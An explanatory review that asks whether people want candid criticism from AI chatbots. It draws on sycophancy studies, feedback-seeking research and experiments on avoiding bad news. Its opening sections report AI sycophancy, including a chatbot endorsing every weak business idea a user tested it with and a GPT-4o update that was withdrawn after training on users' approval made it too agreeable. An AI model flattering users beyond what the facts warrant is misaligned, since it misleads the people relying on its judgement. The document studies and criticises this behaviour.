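# Do People Want Honest Criticism from AI?

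## What counts as wanting criticism?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now comment on their users' essays, code, business plans and private quarrels, and their developers can make those comments gentler or harsher. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tried to find out how much honest criticism people want from chatbots. Their answers differ, partly because they have measured different things and given them the same name.

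Suppose a user gives a chatbot a plan for a company that delivers hot lunches to offices. The plan forecasts a profit in the first year, but the budget leaves out drivers' wages. The chatbot could say that the idea is exciting and the user has a gift for spotting a market. It could give a balanced review that starts with the strengths and mentions the missing wages in the fourth paragraph. Or it could bluntly list the faults: the budget leaves out wages, offices have no reason to leave their current caterers, and the company won't make a profit once wages are included.

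*AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user, who relied on the chatbot for a startup and wanted it to push back, deliberately gave it weak business ideas and reported that it supported all of them. The researchers also found people coping with trauma or isolation who sought out affirming replies and valued them.

### Candid criticism

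Candid criticism is a true, specific statement of what is wrong with someone's work, beliefs or conduct, made whether or not it will please them. "Your budget has no wages for drivers" qualifies. "This needs work" is too vague to qualify, and "nobody eats lunch at the office any more" doesn't qualify because it is false.

A chatbot can make the same criticism warmly or rudely, but experimenters can keep tone constant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots and gave them all identical instructions on tone. Without that control, a low score for a critical AI may mean only that people dislike rudeness.

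People who reject a chatbot that objects whether or not it has reason to may still want criticism. The challenging chatbot in the tone-controlled experiment was told to question users' views and offer counterarguments, seemingly whether those views were sound or weak. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, wrote instructions for an "objective" chatbot that come much closer to candid criticism. It was to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, and hold its position until the user offered new evidence or a good reason, all without needless harshness.

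Criticism is harder to separate from plain factual correction. If a user gets the sales tax rate wrong, a chatbot can supply the right one without calling anyone's judgement into question. Telling the user that the business cannot pay its drivers also starts from a fact, but it judges the user's work. Most research on agreeable AI concerns factual errors like the wrong tax rate. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 dealt with chatbots openly siding with a user's checkable error, while 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. If people want their factual errors corrected, that is weak evidence that they also want their work judged.

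### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts warrant. In everyday use, the word implies a motive. The dictionary entries collected for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe insincere praise of powerful people for gain. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to ancient Greek words for "fig" and "show" and notes that it presupposes a calculating human. AI researchers mostly set motive aside and study the text of the replies, because they can seldom observe intent.

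The phrase "beyond what the facts warrant" matters because praise for the lunch plan is accurate if the plan is good. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model agrees with a user's claim that is incorrect. It applies this test only where the model answers a neutrally worded question correctly, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. A change of answer also proves little by itself, because the user's message may contain real evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. For example, if the user adds that the drivers are two cousins who will work for a share of the company, a chatbot can sensibly soften its objection about wages.

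A business plan has no answer key, though, and researchers need measures that work without one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured three things in each conversation:

- how far the chatbot agreed with the user, as against disagreeing;
- how far it flattered the user, as against criticising;
- what share of the arguments it raised favoured the side the user already leaned towards.

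The first two are ratings on a nine-point scale, and the third is a count. The researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the options in 30 decisions, and an AI model marked which of them came up. Human raters' judgements correlated strongly with the model's. The count picks up omissions that the ratings can miss. A reply that covers demand, convenience and growth but not the drivers' wages gives the user a lopsided picture, even if it contains no compliments or false statements.

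When Rehani and colleagues asked participants to rate chatbot conversations, the ratings fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, so a user may dislike a chatbot's fawning but enjoy its enthusiasm.

Experts consider indirect support for a user's opinion more sycophantic than indirect kindness to the user. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate chatbot behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Indirectly supporting the user's position, such as by using information selectively, averaged 1.20, about the same as supporting it openly (1.13). Unwarranted praise of the user scored 1.74. But indirect behaviours towards the user as a person, a group that included deferential language, mirroring the user's style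 and omitting feedback that might hurt, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. Yet a user who dreads criticism may want the chatbot to omit such feedback. A chatbot can also avoid sycophancy without criticising anything, for instance by setting out several perspectives and taking no side. Evidence that people reject flattery therefore doesn't show that they want candid criticism.

### Three answers from one user

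A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked a general question. A revealed preference is what their choices, ratings, payments or continued use imply they want. A reflective preference is what they want after learning more, thinking it over or seeing the consequences.

The lunch entrepreneur could give a different answer each time. In January, a researcher asks what matters most in an AI adviser, and the entrepreneur says honesty. In February, the entrepreneur reads the three replies to the plan, rates the excited one six out of seven and the blunt list three, and keeps chatting with the excited one. By autumn, the savings have gone on drivers' wages, and the entrepreneur wishes they had followed the blunt list. Or, on reflection, the entrepreneur might conclude that the list would have led them to give up a business whose faults were fixable, or that they knew about the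 wages all along and needed courage more than advice.

These answers may all be sincere, although people sometimes misreport what they want, and the phrasing of a question can sway them, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes. People also find it hard to put their preferences into words. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through their choices than through written instructions, and often did not recognise which method worked better for them.

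Choices are also an imperfect guide to what people want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that behaviour also reflects inattention, misinformation and impulse. Timing alone can reverse a person's choice. In their numerical example, an investment lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, and the person gives half weight to everything after the present moment. If the loss is the sting of criticism and the gain is a better plan, then a week ahead both lie in the future. The sting counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the person wants the criticism. When the reply is about to appear, the sting counts as the full 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so the person would rather hear something nice.

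Behaviour alone cannot show which of the two choices reflects what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from observation without adding some normative assumption. Reflection might help, and Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to the choices of people who know the subject, but they warn that some "education" is little more than marketing. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points to a deeper difficulty, because it starts from the premise that preferences in new situations often form during reflection. If so, the exercise that draws out the entrepreneur's considered view may also partly create it.

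### How researchers measure demand

How people are asked affects what they say they want, as *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) observes of research on software design. The main research methods each miss different things.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | The values people profess, including people who have never used AI | What they would give up for honesty, or how they will take it when it comes |
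| Rating after a chat | How a person received a real reply | Whether they would have preferred a different one; the score also mixes content with tone and length |
| Blind choice between models | Which version people prefer when no brand or label can sway them | How strongly they prefer it, or whether the preference lasts |
| Incentivised choice | A preference that the person may have to live with | Much about high stakes, since the consequence is usually minor |
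| Willingness-to-pay bid | The strength of a preference in money; a negative figure means that the person would pay to avoid the thing | The reason: usefulness and discomfort end up in a single number |
| Retention (the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month) | What people keep doing in ordinary life | Whether satisfaction, habit or a lack of alternatives brings them back |

The data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyse in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) show the weakness of surveys. On a scale of 0 to 100, 1,396 people rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 on average, factuality at 88.7 and fluency at 86.8. Nobody had to trade one for another, so the ratings give little indication of which the respondents would keep if they could not have everything.

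Incentives are a partial remedy. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. Participants did not know how the chatbots differed, but they had a reason to answer truthfully because they knew the experimenters would carry out some of these choices. Bids can also give participants a reason to be truthful. In a common design, a computer draws a random price, and participants buy at that price only if their bid is at least as high. Bidding more than the thing is worth to them risks a bad purchase, and bidding less risks missing a good one, so an honest bid is best, provided they understand the rules.

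Whatever the instrument, a comparison between two chatbots needs comparable users. People who seek out a harsh critic probably differ from people who avoid one, perhaps in confidence or in how finished their work is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce comes from the version they used. But it also gives critical AI to people who would never have asked for it. It therefore measures the average participant's reaction, whereas market demand comes from people who would choose the product.

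Studies use different scales, and researchers often convert their results to an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average.)

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If users of one chatbot rate it 5.5 out of 7 on average, users of another rate theirs 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.25, then *d* is 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user in the first group gives a higher rating than about 66 per cent of the second group. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect can matter a lot to a company with a billion users.

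In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did. That is a fair-sized gap, but it does not show that frequent use caused the difference, because frequency of use was not randomly assigned. People who like chatbots may use them more.

### Why sellers need to know

Companies use revealed preferences to train chatbots and to decide which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. Training scores the model's replies with automatic signals and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were one of those signals in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too agreeable. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different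 versions, and compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the lunch entrepreneur and a million others click thumbs-up on the excited reply, training on those clicks will tend to produce more excited replies, even if nobody at the company meant to flatter.

OpenAI's own guidelines of February 2025 described the ideal chatbot as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*). After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, the company said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

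Measuring whether users return takes a longer view, but it has the same weakness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. In their mathematical model, use can rise whether users get more or less of what they value on reflection, even when the company cares only about their welfare. The company therefore needs evidence other than usage to tell which has happened.

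## When do people seek criticism from one another?

Psychologists had studied how people seek criticism for decades before chatbots arrived, mostly in offices and classrooms where the critic was a boss, teacher or colleague. They call the behaviour feedback-seeking, which means deliberately trying to find out how well one is doing, by asking or by watching for signs. The field grew out of *Feedback as an individual resource* (Ashford and Cummings, 1983), which argued that employees actively seek feedback rather than just waiting for it.

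Researchers since then have mostly described people as weighing the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. Suppose the lunch entrepreneur has a former colleague who ran a catering firm for ten years. The caterer could spot the missing wages in minutes, which might save the entrepreneur a lot of money. But arranging a meeting and explaining the plan takes effort. Asking also puts the entrepreneur's reputation at risk, since the caterer may conclude that the entrepreneur can't draw up a budget. And the answer may hurt even if nobody else hears it, because the entrepreneur would have to give up the belief that they are good at business.

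The entrepreneur could instead mention the plan over dinner and notice whether the caterer asks when it launches. Ashford and Cummings called this monitoring, and they called asking outright inquiry. Monitoring reveals less, but the signs are hard to read. A caterer who changes the subject may have noticed the missing wages, or may just be tired of talking about catering.

### Who seeks feedback, and does it help?

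*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 69 articles on feedback-seeking at work. It excluded studies that measured only intentions or preferences, because people who intend to seek feedback often don't. The results therefore describe behaviour, although employees reported much of it themselves.

The table shows some of their correlations, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, −1 means a perfect negative one, and 0 means no linear relationship.

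| Characteristic | Correlation with feedback-seeking | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing feedback as valuable | 0.44 | 8 |
| Having a leader who supports staff and encourages them to question assumptions | 0.33 | 3 |
| Having received a lot of negative feedback | 0.26 | 3 |
| Having received a lot of positive feedback | 0.23 | 4 |
| Confidence in one's ability to do the job | 0.21 | 5 |
| Wanting to prove one's competence | 0.20 | 7 |
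| Wanting to learn | 0.14 | 10 |
| Performing well in the job | 0.07 | 11 |
| General self-esteem | 0.04 | 4 |
| Being unclear about what the job requires | 0.00 | 9 |
| Seeing feedback as costly | −0.17 | 10 |
| Years with the organisation | −0.19 | 11 |

The value people see in feedback is a better predictor of whether they seek it than the drawbacks they see, but the figure for drawbacks combines asking for feedback with watching for signs of how one is doing. Employees who saw more drawbacks asked for feedback less (−0.25) but watched for signs about as much as anyone else (−0.01). This suggests that the drawbacks lie largely in being seen to ask, since someone who was mainly protecting their self-image ought to avoid the signs as well.

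People who were unclear about their job requirements were no more or less likely to seek feedback (a correlation of zero). People who were more uncertain in general sought slightly less of it (−0.12), though only three studies measured this. Both results count against early theorists' expectation that people seek feedback because they are unsure of themselves.

The weak link between feedback-seeking and performance was also a surprise, since researchers had often written as if the benefit were established. The correlation was 0.07, which means that feedback-seeking accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in employees' performance. Asking for feedback had a somewhat higher correlation with performance (0.13) than watching for it (−0.03), but the figure for watching comes from only two studies. Feedback could still be useful. If struggling employees seek more of it, for example, their low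 ratings would hide some of its benefit.

A bigger problem with treating these figures as evidence about criticism is that studies of feedback-seeking have mostly counted how often people seek feedback, without recording whether they wanted praise or criticism. "Did you like my presentation?" counts the same as "What was wrong with my presentation?" People who want to prove their competence seek feedback at least as much as people who want to learn, and Anseel and colleagues suggest that some of them may ask in public because they expect a compliment. Feedback-seeking also had a correlation of 0.53 with efforts to build relationships at work, so some people may ask for feedback as a way to get to know their colleagues.

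### Experts and beginners

Long-serving employees seek feedback less often, and experience seems to change which kind they value. Susan Ashford found that managers learn with experience to give negative feedback more weight than positive, especially when it comes from superiors. They also learn to trust what peers do more than what peers say when the feedback is negative.

In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) asked 87 American students of French to rate their interest in two kinds of instructor on a seven-point scale. One would emphasise what students did well, and the other would point out mistakes and how to fix them. Advanced students preferred the critical instructor, by 5.45 to 4.25. Beginners rated the two almost equally, with 4.96 for the encouraging instructor and 4.92 for the critical one.

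The finding has grown in the retelling. According to The Learning Scientists' *Two Myths about Feedback (and Why the Myths are Wrong)* (2016), a guest post about the research, beginners "overwhelmingly preferred" the positive instructor. The ratings show a tie. In two later experiments most beginners actually chose criticism:

- **Environmental habits.** Eighty-one students listed what they did to help the environment and chose whether a consultant would tell them about their effective actions or their ineffective ones. Among members of environmental groups, 92 per cent chose the ineffective ones, against 74 per cent of non-members.
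- **Nail care.** Seventy-three women reported how often they had manicures. Half of them answered on a scale that ran from less than once every two years to more than once every two years, which made an ordinary habit look frequent. The others answered on a scale that topped out at once a week. All the women who had been made to feel experienced chose to hear how they could improve, against 74 per cent of the rest, although the two groups had manicures about equally often.

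The nail-care experiment is the strongest evidence that feeling expert makes people seek criticism, because the researchers assigned that feeling at random. Very little experience may be enough to produce it. When 26 students who knew no German practised typing German texts, half asked for criticism after their first 30-second attempt and 82 per cent after their sixth.

Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that people seek more criticism as they gain expertise because they use feedback for a different purpose. Beginners are still deciding whether the activity is worthwhile and whether they can do it, and praise reassures them on both. Experts have settled those questions, so they use feedback to check their progress and take criticism as a sign that they need to try harder.

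People's reactions to the feedback fit this explanation. Two weeks after the students chose, the researchers randomly sent each of them praise or criticism and asked how much of a possible $25 lottery prize they would give to Greenpeace. Environmental group members pledged an average of $8.53 after criticism and $2.92 after praise, while non-members pledged $1.24 after criticism and $8.31 after praise. Whether students received the kind of feedback they had asked for made no detectable difference. Most non-members had asked to hear what they were doing badly, yet they pledged less after criticism than after praise, so beginners may sincerely want criticism and still be discouraged by it.

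These were mild criticisms of recycling habits and fingernails, and the option people chose usually came with advice on how to improve. The high percentages therefore show that people want useful correction, but they are weaker evidence about whether the lunch entrepreneur would want to hear that the whole business is a mistake.

### Shopping for confirmation

Criticism that people haven't asked for can drive them away from the critic. *Shopping for Confirmation* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2016) followed about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States for several years. Every December they reviewed themselves and their colleagues, and every January they listed the colleagues in their network. An employee was more likely to drop a colleague from the January list if that colleague's review had contradicted the employee's self-assessment.

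When employees received an unwelcome review from a colleague they had to keep working with, they tended to seek out new contacts far from their usual circle. Employees who did this performed worse over the following year. These findings come from a conference poster, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

They also ran an experiment with 305 students, who each wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that rated the story two points above or below the student's own rating. Of the students who got the higher review, 70.1 per cent wanted the partner's help in a later trivia game, as did a smaller majority, 56.2 per cent, of those who got the lower one. Students found the lower review more threatening, which statistically accounted for the difference.

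In another experiment, some students had a chance to affirm their self-worth before the bad review arrived. These students didn't find the review threatening, and they kept the partner.

One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has since faced allegations of data fraud, which Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* discusses. The poster also reports no effect sizes for the field study. For both reasons, it deserves less weight than the other work described here.

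### Being admired and being understood

Psychologists have long contrasted two motives for seeking feedback. Self-enhancement is the wish to think well of oneself. Self-verification, the subject of a theory developed by William Swann, is the wish to have others see one as one sees oneself. Both motives lead people with a high opinion of themselves to seek praise, but the motives conflict in people who think poorly of themselves. In 1992 Swann and colleagues reported that when people could choose whom to interact with, many with negative views of themselves picked the person who had formed an unfavourable impression of them.

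A review two points above a student's own rating is as far from the student's self-view as a review two points below it, so students seeking self-verification should have avoided both. They avoided only the lower one, which looks like self-enhancement. But self-verification requires a settled self-view, and few people form a settled view of their creativity from one short story.

The risk of rejection also matters. In 2010 Tracy Kwang and Swann reviewed the studies that tested the two motives against each other. People tended towards self-enhancement when the other person might reject them, and towards self-verification when that risk was low, as in a marriage. People with low opinions of themselves enjoyed praise but thought criticism was more accurate.

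Both motives differ from wanting accurate feedback. A capable writer who believes they have no talent may welcome a savage review because it seems right to them, but an AI that wrote one would be agreeing with a mistaken belief, which is a form of sycophancy. Wanting accurate feedback is a third motive, and Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that it tends to take priority over wanting to feel good when people are trying to change or improve what they do.

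### Critics who keep quiet

Others' reluctance to give criticism also limits how much people receive. In *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), researchers with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces handed out a survey on a university campus. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, four mentioned it to the researcher.

The team suspected that people misjudge how much others want to hear about a problem. They asked some participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would want to hear about one, and asked others to rate how much they thought another person would.

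| Setting | Receivers' own wish for feedback | Givers' estimate of that wish |
|---|---|---|
| Ten imagined situations at work | 7.66 | 6.16 |
| Real incidents that participants remembered | 7.28 | 5.43 |
| Live feedback between friends, housemates or partners | 6.98 | 5.18 |

In the first experiment, would-be critics most underestimated people's wish for criticism when the problem was more serious. People wanted to hear about rude emails and aggressive questions (7.55) almost as much as about sweat stains and torn trousers (7.78), but would-be critics estimated their wish to hear about the more serious problems at only 5.34. People may therefore get especially little criticism of their conduct compared with how much they want.

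The live experiment, with 50 pairs of people who knew each other well, came closest to real criticism. The person giving feedback picked something they wanted to raise, such as reckless driving or unwashed dishes, and the other person learned the topic in two or three words. Then 86 per cent of receivers said that, given the choice, they would rather get the feedback, while only 48 per cent of givers said they would rather give it.

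To check whether receivers had overestimated how well they would take the feedback, the researchers asked them again after the conversation. Receivers had expected the feedback's value to them to be 7.09 out of 10, and afterwards they rated it 6.61, a difference small enough to be chance.

In another experiment, givers underestimated how much receivers wanted feedback, in large part because they didn't see how useful it would be. Givers who first imagined themselves in the receiver's place raised their estimate of the receiver's desire for feedback from 4.21 to 5.75. Those who imagined someone else giving the feedback, which spared them the awkwardness, raised it only to 5.06. Receivers rated their own desire at 7.80 on average. In a final experiment, a public-speaking contest with a $50 prize, speakers improved less when their partners gave them less constructive feedback.

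Gino also co-authored this paper, but according to its author note, Gino helped with the ideas and the writing, and others analyzed the data.

People also expect honesty to go worse than it does. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) told some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In laboratory experiments, they had people answer difficult personal questions truthfully in front of someone close to them, or give that person negative feedback. According to UChicago News' summary, *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, across the experiments honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer together than participants had predicted.

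Abi-Esber and colleagues chose problems that the person didn't know about, could fix and would gain from fixing. The case for speaking up is weaker outside those conditions. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025), a review of research, concludes that honesty usually helps relationships but can damage them when it hurts someone to no purpose, as when a guest criticises the host's cooking. The lunch entrepreneur can still act on criticism about the drivers' wages before the launch. Once the savings are gone, the same criticism is more likely to hurt without helping.

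### What changes when the critic is a machine?

A chatbot removes several of the reasons people avoid asking for criticism. The entrepreneur can paste in the plan at midnight without taking up the caterer's evening or owing a favour. No acquaintance learns that the budget left out wages, unless an employer or someone else can read the conversation. If people are deterred mainly by being seen to ask, as the difference between asking and watching suggests, they should be more willing to ask a machine. In a 1993 experiment by Avraham Kluger and Seymour Adler, participants did ask a computer for feedback more readily than they asked a person. But computers then could do little more than report a score, which is less daunting to ask for than a judgment of work one cares about.

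A chatbot also has no friendship to protect, so it lacks a human critic's main reasons for withholding criticism. Its feedback can still be too positive, because companies train chatbots partly on users' approval.

Criticism from a chatbot still threatens people's self-image. The students in the short-story experiment felt threatened by low ratings even though nothing depended on their stories. If a chatbot points out the missing wages, the entrepreneur has as much reason to doubt their business ability as if the caterer had done so. The chatbot's criticism may even be harder to dismiss, because the entrepreneur can't attribute it to envy or a bad mood. But the entrepreneur can seek confirmation much more easily from chatbots than from people. The food-processing employees had to wait until January to revise their lists, and they couldn't drop some of their critics at all. A chatbot user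 who dislikes an answer can reword the question or ask a rival product within a minute.

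## What will people pay to hear bad news about themselves, or to avoid it?

To measure how much people want to hear bad news about themselves, some economists give them a little money and offer to tell them how they compare with others in intelligence, looks or work. People can spend the money to find out or to stay ignorant. Most people in these experiments want to know or don't care either way. But a minority, often about one in ten, will pay to stay ignorant, which makes no sense in standard economic theory.

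### Why would anyone refuse free information?

In standard theory, information is valuable only because it helps people make better decisions. If the caterer offers the lunch entrepreneur a free verdict on the plan, the entrepreneur has no reason to turn it down, because a useless verdict can be ignored. In *Information Avoidance*, a review of the research, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) mention one exception, which is that ignorance sometimes gives people a strategic advantage over others.

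A simple case of a model by Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, shows the reasoning. Someone can make an investment that returns 1 if they have high ability and 0 if they don't. They think the chance that they have high ability is *x*, and the investment's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without further information, they invest whenever the cost is below *x*, and on average they expect to gain *x*²/2. If they learn their ability first, they invest only if it is high, and they expect to gain *x*/2. The value of knowing is the difference:

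*x*/2 − *x*²/2 = *x*(1 − *x*)/2

This is highest, at 0.125, for someone who thinks they have a 50 per cent chance of having high ability. It falls to 0.045 for someone who is 90 per cent sure and to zero for someone who is certain, but it is never negative.

The result changes if people also get belief-based utility, which is pleasure or pain from what they believe about themselves, apart from any use the belief has. Mobius and colleagues model people who enjoy believing they are capable. These people protect that belief by reacting weakly to news about themselves, especially bad news, but a definitive answer about their ability could destroy it. The model predicts that people with low confidence will pay to avoid the answer and people with high confidence will pay to get it.

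People also miss information for other reasons, such as the time it takes to read. Golman and colleagues therefore say that people actively avoid information only if they know it is available and would avoid it even if it were free. By that standard, a chatbot user who gets a flattering reply without knowing that a harsher one was available hasn't actively avoided criticism.

Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which 5 per cent of participants would give up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes simplex virus type 1. The share was 16 per cent for type 2, which most participants considered more serious.

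Avoiding bad news isn't always a mistake. Golman and colleagues point out that someone at risk of a genetic disease may live happily until symptoms appear, and they count that happiness as a legitimate part of the person's welfare. This argument is weaker when the bad news is about a fault the person can still fix.

### What people bid

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people an IQ test or had other participants rate their looks. Each person then got private feedback that hinted at their final result. People whose early feedback was disappointing were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. In a neutral control task, good and bad early news had the same effect on whether people wanted more information, which suggests the personal subject matter made the difference.

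Mobius and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2005. Students at a private American university took a four-minute IQ quiz online. The main analysis covers 656 of them and excludes those who never revised their beliefs about their performance or revised them in the wrong direction. Each student bid for $2 alone, for $2 plus a private email with their result, and for $2 plus an email and a public web page showing the result. A random price decided whether they bought. To find what the result was worth to each student, the researchers subtracted the bid for $2 alone from the bid for $2 plus the private email.

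On average, students valued learning whether they were in the top half at 17 cents and learning their exact position at 40 cents. In each case, 9 per cent put a negative value on the news. Far more, 71 per cent, would have paid to keep their exact position off the web page, and putting it there lowered the value of learning it by 71 cents on average. This fits the workplace evidence that much of people's reluctance to ask comes from not wanting to be seen asking.

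The bids contain a good deal of error. For example, 89 per cent of students bid less than $2 for a plain $2. Subtracting one bid from another removes consistent underbidding but not random mistakes, so some of the negative values may be mistakes. They can't all be, because students who put a negative value on one kind of news strongly tended to put a negative value on the other.

As the model predicts, students who were more confident of being in the top half were less likely to avoid the news, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that a student who was 75 per cent sure was only two or three percentage points less likely to avoid it than one who was 50 per cent sure.

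This link disappeared when the news was about a real exam. *Student Demand For Relative Performance Feedback* (Castagnetti and Rury, 2023) surveyed introductory economics students at a Californian university within a day or so of their first midterm. Students faced 21 choices, ranging from paying $10 to avoid learning their class rank to paying $10 to learn it, and knew that one choice might be carried out. Of the 1,429 students enrolled, 235 finished the survey, and they had done somewhat better on the exam than their classmates.

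About 43 per cent of students would pay to learn their rank, 46 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 10 per cent would pay to avoid learning it. Those who wanted to know offered $4.30 on average, while those who didn't offered $7.96. The average over all students was $1.02 in favour of knowing, which obscures a small group's strong aversion. Neither students' actual marks nor their beliefs about them predicted what they would pay, so low confidence may not be why people avoid bad news outside the laboratory.

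In the survey, the researchers also told some students, chosen almost at random, their rank. On average, these students then thought they needed to study about an hour and a half more each week to get the grade they wanted. The researchers detected no effect on later exam scores. Students can learn from their rank that they are behind, but not which topics they have misunderstood.

Timing matters to some of the people who avoid such news. Lim (2025), in *To Each Their Own*, paid 693 online workers a cent for each number puzzle they solved and then offered to tell them the average score of 100 earlier workers. They could use part of a 50-cent bonus to get or avoid this figure, either before or after a second round of puzzles. Lim sorted them into four groups:

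- 32 per cent were indifferent to the figure at either time.
- 15 per cent would pay to avoid it before the second round but were indifferent to it afterwards.
- 23 per cent valued it more the better they had done compared with others.
- 30 per cent generally valued it however well they had done, often because they were curious or hoped to learn something.

The second group often mentioned stress or distraction. They were indifferent to seeing the figure afterwards, so they seem to have disliked working under a comparison more than knowing how they compared. They may also have judged their own needs well, because seeing the figure beforehand didn't make them work harder. Seeing it beforehand raised the third group's output by 8.7 per cent, but those workers wanted the figure most when it would flatter them, so they were hardly seeking criticism.

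Lim calculates that showing the figure to the avoiders afterwards and to everyone else beforehand would raise welfare by up to 48 per cent compared with treating everyone alike. Delaying an average score does little harm, unlike delaying criticism of a plan that is about to launch.

Psychologists Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg also think that people who avoid information are often postponing it. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study*, their February 2026 article describes people who wait until after a holiday to open medical results because they fear how they will feel. At other times people seek out painful information, also to manage their emotions.

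People may also avoid bad news because others do. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) presents a model in which ignorance can spread when it harms others. If the entrepreneur's business partner refuses to look at the costs, the company's prospects get worse, and the entrepreneur has more bad news to dread.

People behave this way only partly to protect their image. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* reports experiments with 6,421 people that compared a choice that could threaten participants' image with nearly identical versions that could not. Image concerns increased avoidance, but by substantially less than earlier research had suggested.

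People can also choose feedback that obscures bad news. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, let people choose how to get feedback about either their IQ rank or a random number. They were less likely to choose the most informative kind when it concerned their IQ, and many chose feedback that made bad news less noticeable. A chatbot user could do the same by asking for a "balanced" review.

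### How far people discount bad news

People who do hear bad news can still give it too little weight. Before the bidding, Mobius and colleagues gave each student four reports on whether they had scored in the top half, and explained that each report had a 75 per cent chance of being right. After each report, students estimated their chance of being in the top half, and could win $3 under rules that rewarded honest answers.

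Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a student who starts at 50 per cent should move to 75 after a good report and to 25 after a bad one. At the average rates the researchers estimated, the student would move only to about 60 after a good report and 42 after a bad one. Students underreacted to all news, and somewhat more to bad news. Among the 224 students who got two good and two bad reports, which should have cancelled out, confidence still rose by 4.8 percentage points on average.

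To test whether self-regard was responsible, the researchers had some of the students repeat the exercise a month later with reports about a robot's performance. Students responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves. But the main comparison included only about 40 students, too few to establish whether the extra discounting of bad news also shrank when the news was about the robot.

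Later experiments disagree about that extra discounting:

- **Evidence that self-regard causes it.** Drobner and Goerg (2022), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, changed how much a task seemed to matter to people's self-image and found that this made them revise their beliefs more optimistically. People who had received more bad news also played down the task's importance to their self-image.
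- **Evidence against.** Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared news about people themselves, news about money and neutral news. People treated good and bad signals differently in all three settings, which self-regard can't explain.
- **News about money.** *Belief updating* reports no difference between reactions to good and bad financial news. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), people judged an outcome 1.7 percentage points more likely on average when it would pay them more.
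- **A failed replication.** Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported lopsided reactions even to news about neutral life events. Garrett and Sharot tried to reproduce this in 2023 and found no such bias.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva, writing for the Institute for Replication, say the evidence is mixed on how people react to news about themselves. It better supports a general tendency to underreact than a special resistance to bad news. Even in the original experiment, students adjusted their beliefs less than Bayes' rule implies after both good and bad news, and the difference between the two was small by comparison.

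In Castagnetti and Rury's survey, students who learned that they had overestimated their rank on the exam lowered their estimated chance of being in the top half of the class for ability by 13.7 percentage points. But they answered moments after seeing their rank, so they had little time to explain it away.

### An illustration: the honest critic and the flatterer

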